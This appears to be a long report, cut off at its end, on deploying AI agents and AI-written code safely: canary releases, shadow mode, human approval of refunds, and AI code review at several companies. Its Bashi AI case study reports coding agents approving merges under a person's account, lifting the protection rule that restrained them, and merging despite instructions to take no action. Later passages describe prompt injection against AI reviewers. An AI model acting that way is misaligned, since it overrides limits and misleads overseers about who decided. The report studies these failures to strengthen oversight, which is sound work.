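Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a first stage that usually lasts between a few hours and a day and screens for acute problems, such as a fivefold increase in crashes. AWS recommends alarms that automatically start a rollback when quality falls below a threshold. Both could miss a wrong refund because the payment system records it as a successful call, so someone at the shop has to check a sample of the payments.

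Canary releases are also a response to AI-written code. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect AI to write more of the code at their company, CloudKitchens, and describe canary releases as a lighter safeguard than human inspection. CloudKitchens uses them for over 80% of its service releases.

#### Wider stages

If the small release goes well, the team might expand it to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. Each step provides enough data to detect smaller losses than the last, and some faults appear only under heavy load. Google advises against running several canaries at once, since their effects can mix. A similar problem occurred with Claude Code in spring 2026, when three changes reached different groups of users at different times. Anthropic found that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

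### Claude Code's staff-first releases

Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its own employees and some early customers before it releases them to everyone. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu told Willison (2026) that a feature must reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention (the share of people who keep using it) before public release. Auto mode, for example, uses a classifier to replace most permission prompts. Anthropic's staff used it from January, and the public got it on 24 March.

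A clear target makes it easier to drop a feature that only its author likes. But retention measures only whether people want something. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also brought users back more often, and an agent that paid refunds too readily would probably have high retention too.

Employees can also miss faults that the public will find. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code internally without catching the March bug that made it discard its earlier reasoning, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They missed it even when they tested the public build.

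A staff trial suits Claude Code better than it would suit the refund tool. Anthropic's engineers write software, so they use the product much as customers do. The shop's employees rarely return parcels and have little reason to cheat the support agent, and they already know what it is supposed to do. Their trial would be more useful if the shop gave them test orders and asked them to try to get refunds they weren't owed.

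### How long a limited release must run

Suppose the shop has grown, and its support agent now handles 100,000 sessions a day. The shop releases the new version to 1% of customers, so that version handles about 1,000 sessions a day. All of them use the new prompt, so a bad instruction could cause trouble in any of them. If refunds occur in 0.5% of sessions, the new version calls `issue_refund` only about five times a day.

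The rule for clean test cases also applies to live calls. A fault that affects a share *p* of calls has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3/*p* independent calls. For a fault that affects 1% of calls, that means about 300 calls, or 60 days at five calls a day. A prompt fault that affects 1% of conversations has the same chance of appearing within 300 sessions, which take about seven hours.

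| Share of customers | Sessions a day | Refund calls a day | Time to reach 300 refund calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 60 days |
| 5% | 5,000 | 25 | 12 days |
| 20% | 20,000 | 100 | 3 days |
| 100% | 100,000 | 500 | About 14 hours |

A one-day canary could therefore test the prompt reasonably well while barely testing the tool. A dashboard showing "1,000 sessions, no problems" would hide this, so the reviewer should ask how many times the new version has called each new tool.

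The figure of 300 also depends on somebody recognising the fault when it happens. If staff check half of the refunds, the shop needs about 600 calls, or 120 days at 1%. A long trial can also mix results from different versions, because within two months the team will want to change the prompt again and the provider may replace the model.

A small release helps most with common faults. If every refund were wrong and the shop took a day to notice, it would make five wrong payments at 1% exposure and 500 at full release. For the fault in 1% of calls, the shop should expect about three wrong refunds per 300 calls at any level of exposure. At 1% exposure, those 300 calls take two months, so the shop has more time to find the first wrong refund before the next.

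### Testing a tool that customers rarely trigger

The shop can avoid the 60-day wait by creating its own test refund requests, recording what the new version would have done in real conversations, or having a person approve the first real payments.

#### Simulated requests

The shop can run 300 invented refund requests in an afternoon, with `issue_refund` connected to the payment company's test system. This resembles the evaluation before deployment, but the requests pass through the deployed software with its real settings. The team can include conditions rare in real traffic, such as an order with no delivery date or a payment service that takes a minute to reply. At Google, a simulated policy with blank fields would very likely have exposed the fault in May.

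Google warns that artificial traffic is good at reaching all of the code but poor at reproducing the many states a live system can be in. In a billing system, it might also cause charges to real credit cards. Artificial requests are also likely to be tidier than those of real customers, who attach blurred photos, change their minds and ask about two orders at once.

#### Recording proposed calls

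In shadow mode, the new version can process all 100,000 sessions without issuing any refunds. It would propose about 500 refunds a day, so the shop would have 300 proposals in about 14 hours. The current support agent passes refund requests to staff, so the shop will also have an employee's decision on most of these requests. The reviewer can concentrate on the disagreements, some of which will be staff errors.

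The shop could save money by copying only the conversations that reach staff. But it would then miss one of the faults it most needs to find, which is the new version offering refunds to people who had only asked where their parcel was.

Shadow mode records the new version's tool calls without running them, so it can't show their consequences. Suppose the new version proposes a $30 refund on a $50 order. The stand-in for the refund tool has to return a result, and if it returns "paid", the model continues as though the customer had the money. But the customer saw only the current version's reply, which passed them to staff, and writes back about that. The new version's record of the conversation no longer matches what happened, so its later proposals are weak evidence of how it would behave after release.

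The missing payment also affects the checks. The real function subtracts earlier refunds from the order total, but here there are none to subtract. If the new version proposes the same $30 refund again, the check will accept it, although it would have refused it in production. The payment company might also have rejected a refund that looked fine in the recording. A more elaborate stand-in could catch the repeated refund by keeping its own list of pretend refunds. It still couldn't show whether a customer would dispute the amount, or whether more people would ask for refunds once they heard that the agent paid quickly.

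#### A person approves each early call

The shop has to make real payments to see their real consequences, but it can have a person check each one first. iamstackwell-com.pages.dev proposes a flag with three settings: the agent only observes, drafts an action for approval, or carries it out. In the drafting setting, the support agent prepares a refund, and an employee reviews the conversation, the order and the amount before the payment goes out.

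This adds little work, since staff already handle every refund request from beginning to end. At one minute each, 500 prepared refunds a day would take a little over eight hours of staff time. The shop could therefore offer the new version to all customers in this mode and collect 300 supervised calls in less than a day, although a week would give it a better mix of customers and problems.

The shop should record how often employees change or refuse a proposal. If they actually read 300 proposals and correct none, the error rate is probably below 1%. At 500 refunds a day of at most $50 each, that could still mean five wrong payments a day, totaling up to $250. The owner can compare this with the cost of staff time spent on review. It may be sensible to let the agent pay refunds under $20 by itself and keep approval for the rest.

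Some faults will appear only after employees stop approving payments. Employees may stop a fraudster without suspecting fraud, for example because his photo looks odd, and he will try again once nobody checks photos. The first week of automatic payments should therefore be limited to a small share of customers and a low daily amount, even if the supervised trial went well.

### Approving changes to the flag

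Turning a flag on or off can change what customers experience as much as a deployment can, even without new code. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes an incident three weeks before the June outage, in which a configuration change disabled a flag by mistake. The flag controlled how virtual machines report their state to other parts of the system. Checks that should have forced a gradual rollout failed to start, and the change spread quickly. Customers had trouble creating and stopping machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

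Engineers received an alert after 45 minutes but began the rollback more than six hours later. The rollback took 26 minutes. A record of who changed which flag, and when, can shorten the search for the cause. The incident also shows that turning a flag off isn't always safe, because other software may depend on a feature already in use. Hodgson recommends removing most release flags within a week or two.

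Configuration changes have continued to cause this kind of failure. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter for Google's Gemini models activated a code path that mishandled certain requests. Customers had errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026), which promised mandatory validation checkpoints in its rollouts.

At the shop, the approved bundle includes the feature flags, so moving from 1% of customers to 5% would change the hash and cancel the approval. To spare the reviewer from approving every step again, the bundle can include the rollout plan: the share of customers at each stage, the number of refund calls required before the next one, and the results that stop the release. The pipeline can then follow the plan automatically and involve a person only when a result falls outside it.

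The switch from supervised to automatic payments should stay outside that plan. It changes only one setting, but it gives the agent more autonomy, so it belongs in the tier where AWS calls for a business owner's review. The owner should see the record of corrected refunds before agreeing to it.

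## Bashi AI: whether an approval shows that a person decided

The shop's business owner must approve the switch to automatic refunds, and GitHub would record that approval under the owner's account. If a coding agent had access to the account and submitted the approval itself, the record would look the same. Agents routinely did this at Bashi AI, a startup in London. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares the company's review records with saved transcripts of its agents' work. Over two weeks, 27% of the merges into the main branch had been approved only by agents using the account of Manji, the technical lead.

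### A team of three and its agents

Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients asked how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, a common review of a company's controls over customer data. For this audit, a company is expected to authorise, test and approve its software changes, but a second person doesn't have to review them. Bashi AI chose to offer reviews by a second person as evidence of its controls. Every change to the main branch or to production would have to pass a required check and be approved from an account other than the author's.

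The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once. One session assigned work and carried out merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. These agents all used Manji's GitHub login and had no GitHub identities of their own. The login could open, approve and merge pull requests, and change the protection rules. The engineers' agents used the engineers' logins.

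The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker, and he infers the link from the fact that they came from his account. This inference looks sound, because saved transcripts contained the command that opened 330 of the 342 pull requests he could check. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, since Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

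### The test for each merge

A merge passes Manji's test if GitHub's records meet two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the exact revision that went in. This must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
2. The required check passed on the same revision before the merge. If the check ran several times, the last run to start before the merge is the one that counts.

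GitHub identifies each revision by a hash, much as the shop identifies its whole agent. Suppose an engineer approves a pull request at 2:00 and an agent adds a correction at 2:05. A merge at 2:10 would fail the test unless someone had approved the corrected revision and the check had passed on it.

GitHub enforces the same conditions on a protected branch, so every merge there should pass. The test is still useful because it doesn't rely on that enforcement and can find merges made while protection was off. It took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough that a team could run the test regularly.

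| Period and destination | Merges | Exact revision approved | Check passed on exact revision | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26.3%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69.5%) |
| Enforced, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| Enforced, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These figures leave out pull requests from a bot that updates software libraries. During setup, merges with missing evidence nearly always lacked the approval. No other account had approved 264 of the merges beforehand, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. Administrators could still merge without approval then, so the low rate reflects a period before the team enforced its gate.

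### Why 71 agent-submitted approvals are not 71 missing decisions

An engineer's account had approved 192 of the 263 merges into the main branch. For the other 71, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, but GitHub recorded it as an engineer's change approved by the technical lead.

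Manji sometimes decided himself to accept a change and had a session submit the approval. At other times he left the judgement to a session that he had told to look for faults. Both kinds of approval leave identical records, and he didn't note which were which, so nobody can now count the merges that no person decided on.

The other 192 weren't necessarily human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews. So 27% is the share of merges known to depend on an agent's submission, and the share that nobody reviewed could be lower or higher.

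Public records have the same weakness. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 agent-related pull requests, mostly from spring and summer 2025, and concluded that people almost always kept the authority to merge. Automated accounts made only 54 merges, and a person had reviewed 33 of those changes first. But the study identified agents by account type and login name, so it would have counted Manji's account as a person, even though agent sessions issued at least 262 of that account's 317 merges from 28 September onwards. Published rates of human review in public repositories may also count some agents working through people's accounts. The paper adds that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in its data.

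### How changes got past the gate

#### Suspended protection

Manji's login let his agents change the approval rule meant to restrain them. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and nine pull requests merged before the rule came back. During an emergency security repair the following week, scripts turned enforcement off before individual merges and back on straight afterwards. Of the 18 merges that failed the test in the transition period, 14 received approval later and 4 never did.

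Someone who looked at the settings at almost any other moment would have seen the rule in force. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, and the company's GitHub plan didn't include programmatic access to the audit log. Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a change log, which would miss any changes that someone made by hand on the website and didn't record.

Written instructions didn't restrain the agents. In August, a session told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. A technical mechanism fully enforced only three, and 35 existed only as text.

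#### A failed check recorded as a pass

On 1 October the merge script recorded four changes as having passed the required check, although the check had failed on three of them and had not started on the fourth. The script had read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required check. Protection was off for the security repair, so nothing else stopped the merges. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes may not have caused the failures. But the change log, which an auditor might have read, was still wrong.

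A false pass can also come from outside the merge script. GitHub says that by default, any person or program with write access to a repository can set the result of a status check, but teams can choose to accept results from only one app. The shop should use that option because its coding agent needs write access. GitHub also allows a merge when a check was skipped, so a reviewer should confirm that the check ran.

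#### Approvals for outdated revisions

On 14 October an agent had to combine eight pull requests, each building on the one below. It merged the upper seven into one another's branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in line, so six of them merged with an approval the engineer had given to an older revision. Their checks started 8 to 11 minutes later and all passed.

These merges broke no rule, because protection covered only the main branch and production. The gate applied when the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, was ready to merge into the main branch. GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval of the bottom pull request, and the engineer approved the combined revision before it merged. This is a reasonable way to work, though the records don't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its separate parts.

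Tying approvals to exact revisions also creates repetitive work. GitHub dismissed 106 approvals in less than three weeks, 29 of them because someone had brought a branch up to date with the main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort. Frequent repeat requests could make reviewers less attentive, as permission prompts did in Anthropic's experiment. A merge queue, which tests each change against the latest shared code without requiring the author to update the branch, might avoid some of these repeat approvals. The team had prepared one but had not turned it on.

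#### Conditional approvals

Just after the study period, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that they fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the correction for one of them.

If the shop's owner wrote "approved, once the daily limit is 80 calls", the gate would let `issue_refund` through with no limit. The owner should request changes instead, which normally blocks the merge. But if the owner is then unavailable, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss that request, unless the team restricts that power. It would be safer to have the pipeline check that the limit exists than to rely on either kind of comment.

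### What the two engineers said they read

Manji asked the engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2, to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4 on whether they read and understood every changed line in agents' pull requests. E1 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." E1 answered 2 and E2 answered 3 on whether they knew if an agent had prepared a pull request from a colleague's account.

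E1's review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks their findings, edits the text and decides whether to block the change. E1 does more than approve a summary, but could still miss a fault the agents didn't find. E2 checks the tests that agents write and looks for unnecessary complexity.

E1 and E2 both said review was most useful when they compared the change with something outside the diff. E1 ran one test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. The problem was fixed before the merge. E2's example was boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what the code should accept. E2 said review added little when it meant reading only the diff, "like a model would".

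Two people's answers can't establish how often any of this happens, and they may have been reluctant to admit shallow reviews to Manji, who was their manager. Their advice does fit the shop's experience. The reviewer caught the double refund by trying a second request on the same order, though the tidy code gave no reason to try one.

### Remedies tried and untried

Three days after the study period ended, the team had adopted one of the main remedies Manji lists. He planned to introduce several others before the audit.

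| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The merge script reads the required check on the exact revision | Failed checks recorded as passes | In use |
| Each agent role has its own GitHub identity | Agents' actions appear under a person's name | Planned |
| Only approvals from designated people count | An agent's approval satisfies the rule | Planned |
| Only people can change the protection settings | Agents suspend the rule they work under | Planned |
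| Someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it | A late change goes in without a second person's approval | Planned |
| The team runs the merge test on a schedule | Nobody notices merges outside the gate | Run once, for the study |

Separate identities would make the record more accurate but wouldn't stop agents from approving changes. On GitHub, an agent with permission to open a pull request can also submit reviews, so the rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. A team can do this by listing only people in its code-owners file, which records who is responsible for which files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes another option, a rule that can require, for example, two approvals from a security team for any change to login code. The same rule could protect the shop's payment files, as long as every member of the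 named team is a person.

These rules fail if agents can still use a designated person's login. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agents carry their own identifiers and credentials with a limited scope and lifetime, which it calls "traceable identity". *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, asking a person to approve individual actions, and recording who authorised each one. If the agent itself writes "approved by the owner", that is much weaker evidence, because it could do so without asking. The owner's decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use, such as a security key that the owner must touch.

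If Manji had approved the 71 changes himself, he would have done about five reviews a day, which at 20 minutes each would have taken an hour and 40 minutes. That is a large part of a technical lead's time, but a company can make room for it if it wants to tell clients that two people stand behind every change. A company unwilling to spend that time could make a narrower promise, such as human review of changes that touch confidential data.

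### Copilot approvals under Copilot's name

GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals lets a team rely on an AI reviewer openly. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but this assessment alone doesn't count towards the required approvals. Administrators must first allow Copilot's approvals to count, and they can control this setting for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository.

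New commits cancel Copilot's approval. GitHub still labels the feature a public preview. Repository administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals to particular file paths, so the shop could accept them for documentation but require a person's approval for prompts, permissions and refund code.

This gives an auditor better evidence than Bashi AI's arrangement, because Copilot's decision appears under Copilot's name. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes fields that programs can use to identify Copilot's reviews, so the shop can count AI and human approvals separately. But Copilot's review still involves no human judgement, so a company that promised clients a second person's review would break that promise by relying on Copilot.

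Copilot is also not fully independent of the change it reviews. It reads its custom instructions from the pull request's proposed branch, which GitHub presents as a convenient way to test new instructions. A coding agent could therefore alter the instructions for the review of its own work, so a person needs to approve changes to those files. Copilot also closes its own comments when it judges that a later commit has addressed them, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Meeting a rule that all comments must be resolved therefore no longer shows that a person checked the fixes.

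Since August, Copilot has also been able to review pull requests from its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which examines who is responsible for agents' work, quotes GitHub's rule that a human must review and merge the agent's draft pull requests. The coding agent can't approve or merge a pull request. A team that turns on Copilot's approvals should confirm with a trial pull request that its repository still requires a person's approval.

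### What an auditor would need

By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects the SOC 2 auditor to look. The auditor would see approvals by the technical lead and have no reason to question them. Manji plans to disclose the agents' role in the company's description of its controls, which is honest but can't replace the missing record of who decided.

Manji's own study would also need an independent check. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. Agents helped write the change log. The study covers one repository at one company, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Its counts of approvals and checks are more reliable than its explanations, because they come from GitHub's records and he had little reason to invent results that embarrass his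 own team. He suggests that one of the engineers rerun the test, since outsiders can't see the private repository.

An auditor also needs to know what the required check contained on a given day. Bashi AI split its check into several jobs on 7 October but kept the name `test`, so a pass on 6 October and a pass on 8 October may be evidence of different things. The protection settings need a history that records the time, author and purpose of every change for the same reason.

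For the switch to automatic refunds, the shop should store the bundle hash, the owner's decision, the results the owner saw and the version of the tests that produced them. If an agent summarized the change for the owner, the shop should store that summary too, so that someone investigating a wrong refund can tell whether the owner missed a warning or never received one.

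## Anthropic at 30,000 changes a day: which changes a person still reviews

Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. On its busiest day in September 2026, it merged about as many changes every 40 minutes as Bashi AI did in about twelve weeks, when it merged 786 pull requests. Reading 2,500 changes a day at ten minutes each would take 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour days. Reading 30,000 a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people.

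The figure of 30,000 changes a day is probably a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 in early September and a maximum of 30,401 on 9 September. Reading even 17,000 changes a day would take about 350 full-time reviewers. Anthropic instead requires a person to approve changes to some of its code, lets AI reviewers approve changes to the rest, and has people read a sample of the AI approvals.

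### Sorting the code by risk

Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Clinton. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, human review limited how fast the team could move. Anthropic sorted its codebase into tiers by risk and decided how much review to automate in each. Some entire codebases still require strict human approval, while in others Claude can review and merge a change that no person reads. Clinton also writes that engineers own "final approval", which for those unread changes can only mean that they are responsible for the result.

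He describes the code that people still review as "regulated or truly critical". Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, is more specific about the Claude Code team, whose engineering she directs. People there used to review everything. Claude now handles style, bugs and tests. Lawyers judge legal risk, product managers and designers decide whether a feature makes sense, and specialists review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system accepts something from a less trusted source. Fung expects this division to change as models improve. By her current list, a security specialist should join the business owner in reviewing the shop's `issue_refund`.

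Anthropic assigns tiers to parts of the code, so an engineer can't avoid review by calling a change minor, as someone could under AWS's scheme. But a change in a low-risk part of the code can still affect a more sensitive part. If the shop kept a price-rounding function in a low-risk folder, and the refund function used it, an AI reviewer could approve a change to the rounding that altered every refund. The shop should give shared code the tier of the most sensitive program that depends on it.

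Claude also affects how much review a new project gets. Before coding starts, an application built on Claude checks the design for security problems, and teams can approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low-risk enough. A mistake here could let a whole project skip review by the security team, so the samples that people read should include some of these early decisions.

### Checks before the merge and in staging

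When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, several AI reviewers each check it for a narrow kind of problem. They can consult records of past incidents. Conventional security scanners post their findings on the same pull request. The AI reviewers must write a proof that each of their findings is valid. Clinton says that as confidence in the findings grew, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. He doesn't say how many of those comments led to a fix.

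More review comments can also make the code worse. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic calls adversarial review, in which a model tries to find flaws in work, "incredibly effective in many ways" but sometimes myopic. Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of a new system in response to hypothetical concerns.

Automated tests also run before the merge, and they have become a bottleneck of their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of test and build jobs rose 25-fold in six months. Engineers patched the test-selection service three times before they found a sustainable solution. To save time, such a service runs only the tests that a change could affect, so a pass means only that the selected tests passed. At the shop, a selector that follows links between code files might find nothing that depends on the prompt, which is a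 text file, and skip the evaluation suite. The shop should therefore run the suite on every prompt edit.

Further security tests run in staging, before production. Anthropic hires outside testers to attack major launches and periodically scans the running software for faults invisible in the code. It is now introducing continuous AI scans because periodic ones can't keep up with deployment. Clinton says the faults still present at this stage are among the hardest to find. Some arise when two services make incompatible assumptions, like the shop's possible mix-up of dollars and cents.

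Anthropic tries out each new AI reviewer in shadow mode, where its comments go to a person for approval until it has earned trust. The security team also inserts malicious changes to see whether the reviewer catches them. Because the team knows how many faults it planted, it can estimate how often the reviewer misses them. If a reviewer finds 45 out of 50, its miss rate on faults of that kind is about 10%. It could miss a larger share of real faults, since the team can plant only the kinds it has thought of.

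### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Clinton estimates that the automated checks now in place would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company sells the model that does the reviewing. Clinton doesn't say how many incidents the company examined or how it decided that a check would have caught a bug.

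The AI reviewers' access to past incidents could inflate the estimate. A reviewer that has read about a failure will find the same bug more easily than a new one. A fair test would hide each incident, and any lessons the company drew from it, before showing the reviewer the change that caused it.

All of those bugs got past whatever review Anthropic had at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But the estimate leaves out the bugs that human reviewers caught, because those never caused an incident. To learn whether AI review can replace human review, the company would also have to count how many of the bugs caught by human reviewers the AI reviewers miss.

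### What a sample can detect

Anthropic logs every automated approval with the evidence and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample. If it were 2% of 30,000 changes, people would read 600 a day, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

The chance that a sample of share *s* includes at least one of *k* faulty changes is approximately:

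chance = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Faulty changes among 30,000 | Average number in a 2% sample | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |

These chances hold only if readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of 50 falls from 64% to about 40%.

A sample like this measures the process. If a new model made the AI reviewers careless and the number of faulty changes rose from 50 a day to 200, readers would on average see 20 in a five-day week instead of 5, and someone would probably investigate. One day's sample is much less informative. Finding no faults in 600 changes is consistent with a fault rate of up to 0.5%, by the same rule the shop used for its clean test cases, and at 30,000 changes that could mean 150 faulty ones.

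The sample doesn't block any particular change. If only one of the day's 30,000 changes pays refunds to strangers, there is a 98% chance that nobody reads it, and if someone does, it may already be live. Engineers can then search the log for other changes that the AI reviewer approved on similar grounds, so one discovery can lead to several corrections.

Weighting the sample by risk makes reviewers much more likely to find a fault. Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 changes are in riskier code and contain 40 of the 50 faults. If people read 500 of those and only 100 of the other 27,000, the chance of finding at least one fault rises above 99%. A particular faulty change still has only a 17% chance of being sampled if it is in the riskier code, and less than 0.5% if it is in the other code. The total number of faults is also harder to estimate from a weighted sample, because each fault found in the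 riskier group stands for 6 and each one in the other group for 270.

In the same 100 hours, people could instead read 300 changes, or 1% of the day's total, for 20 minutes each before the merge and stop the bad ones. If a company can identify the 1% that could do lasting harm, requiring human approval for those changes is the better use of the time. The company still needs the sample to check whether it is wrongly sorting dangerous changes into the other 99%.

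### Incidents at Honeycomb and review tiers at Cloudflare

Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, has published figures on what happens to incidents as the volume of changes grows. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026.

| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1.0 |
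| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Honeycomb was merging about 2.5 times as many changes as before. After the first quarter, incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than merges, but that reversed in the second quarter. Honeycomb now concludes that incidents rise roughly in proportion to merges. It has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, which it attributes to feature flags, restricted access and barriers between components, but it acknowledges that the teams handling incidents are under strain.

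Honeycomb also hired engineers and changed its priorities during this period, so we can't tell from the figures how much AI contributed. The company also kept human review. Its most independent agent writes changes unsupervised, but a person has to request each one and people review the result. That agent accounted for only 8.4% of merges in June.

If incidents grew in proportion to merges, Anthropic would have a serious problem. Merges have risen twelvefold, from 2,500 a day to 30,000, so the company would have to cut incidents per change by more than 90% to keep the total constant. If the AI reviewers prevented a third of the incidents that would otherwise occur, there would still be eight times as many as before. Better models may introduce fewer faults, but Clinton gives no incident counts that would show this.

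He also cites better results at Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. But a company can have less downtime even with more incidents, if it fixes each one faster. That would also fit Honeycomb's stated goal of keeping each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of failures constant.

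*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the network services company Cloudflare, describes AI reviewers in more detail. Cloudflare's system has processed tens of thousands of merge requests, its term for pull requests. Up to seven specialised agents look for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, checks doubtful ones against the source code, and approves or blocks the change.

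The rules favour approval. The system approves a change if its only problem is a single warning, and blocks a change only for a critical fault or a danger to production. The security reviewer has instructions to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, because developers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many. A person can also force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment, for example during an emergency repair, and the system records the override.

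Cloudflare decides how many agents to use mainly from the size of the diff. A change of up to 10 lines in no more than 20 files gets the coordinator and one general reviewer. Larger changes get more agents, and any change to a file whose path suggests it is security-related gets all of them. Size is a poor guide to the risk of a prompt edit. The shop's coding agent deleted a single instruction about confirming customers' identity. In a file called `support_prompt.txt`, that edit would probably have gotten only the coordinator and one general reviewer.

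The system also removes some files from the diff before any agent sees it, including lock files, which record the exact version of every package a program uses. Lock files are long and machine-generated, so removing them saves a lot of reading. But an update of `postmark-mcp` from version 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 could change nothing except a lock file, and then it would not show up in the reviewers' diff. A team that filters out lock files needs a separate check for new package versions.

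### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

Honeycomb and Cloudflare added AI to a process that still includes people. Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop reviewing most changes. His paper draws on existing studies instead of a new experiment.

He starts from the purposes of code review, which are to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes. He argues that agents can serve all of these at lower cost, since they can read a file's full history, run the tests, and explain the change to anyone who asks. He also argues that human reviewers are worse at finding defects than people assume, citing a Microsoft study whose title states that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors.

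His second argument is that requiring people to review code written by agents is unsustainable. The code looks plausible and passes its tests, and reading it carefully takes so long that reviewers start approving it without doing so. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and reviewers read less carefully. The company then loses much of the speed it gained from AI, and the reviews provide little assurance.

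Finally, he claims that the drawbacks of human review now outweigh its benefits. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes can wait for days. As agents improve, there are fewer defects that only a person would catch.

Monperrus's argument about volume is hard to dispute, since reviewing one day's changes would take a person 625 working days, but his argument about quality has a gap. He cites research that found AI review comments comparable with those of trained people, but he has just described people as unreliable at finding serious bugs, so matching them would not show that AI reviews well. He also relies on benchmarks in which an agent fixes an issue that somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has mentioned. However, the studies of AI review he cites date from 2022 and 2023, and current models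 are far more capable, so the studies' age probably makes his case look weaker than it is.

Despite the title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code that a named person must be legally responsible for. In practice, this is close to what Clinton and Fung describe. For everything else, he wants people to step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a defined risk threshold. The threshold is more dependable, because an AI reviewer that is confidently wrong will not report uncertainty.

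#### Shared blind spots

Like Hope's review panel, an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus accepts this and proposes several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, including specialised ones for security. Clinton goes further and says that Anthropic's narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate instructions and contexts help, but reviewers that run on the same model could still share that model's knowledge gaps.

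When a company relies on several reviewers, it matters a great deal whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, three reviewers will together miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of faults. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that no reviewer can see, the three will together miss about 10%, and adding a fourth will barely change that. A company can estimate the overlap by planting faults and recording which reviewers miss each one.

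A person can catch some of the mistakes that the models all miss, though people have common blind spots too. Reviewing models are also open to prompt injection. An attacker can put instructions to the model in a code comment or a variable name, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. Cloudflare strips out the markers that would let text in a change's description pass as part of the model's instructions. That blocks one route, but the model still has to read the code.

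#### Accountability

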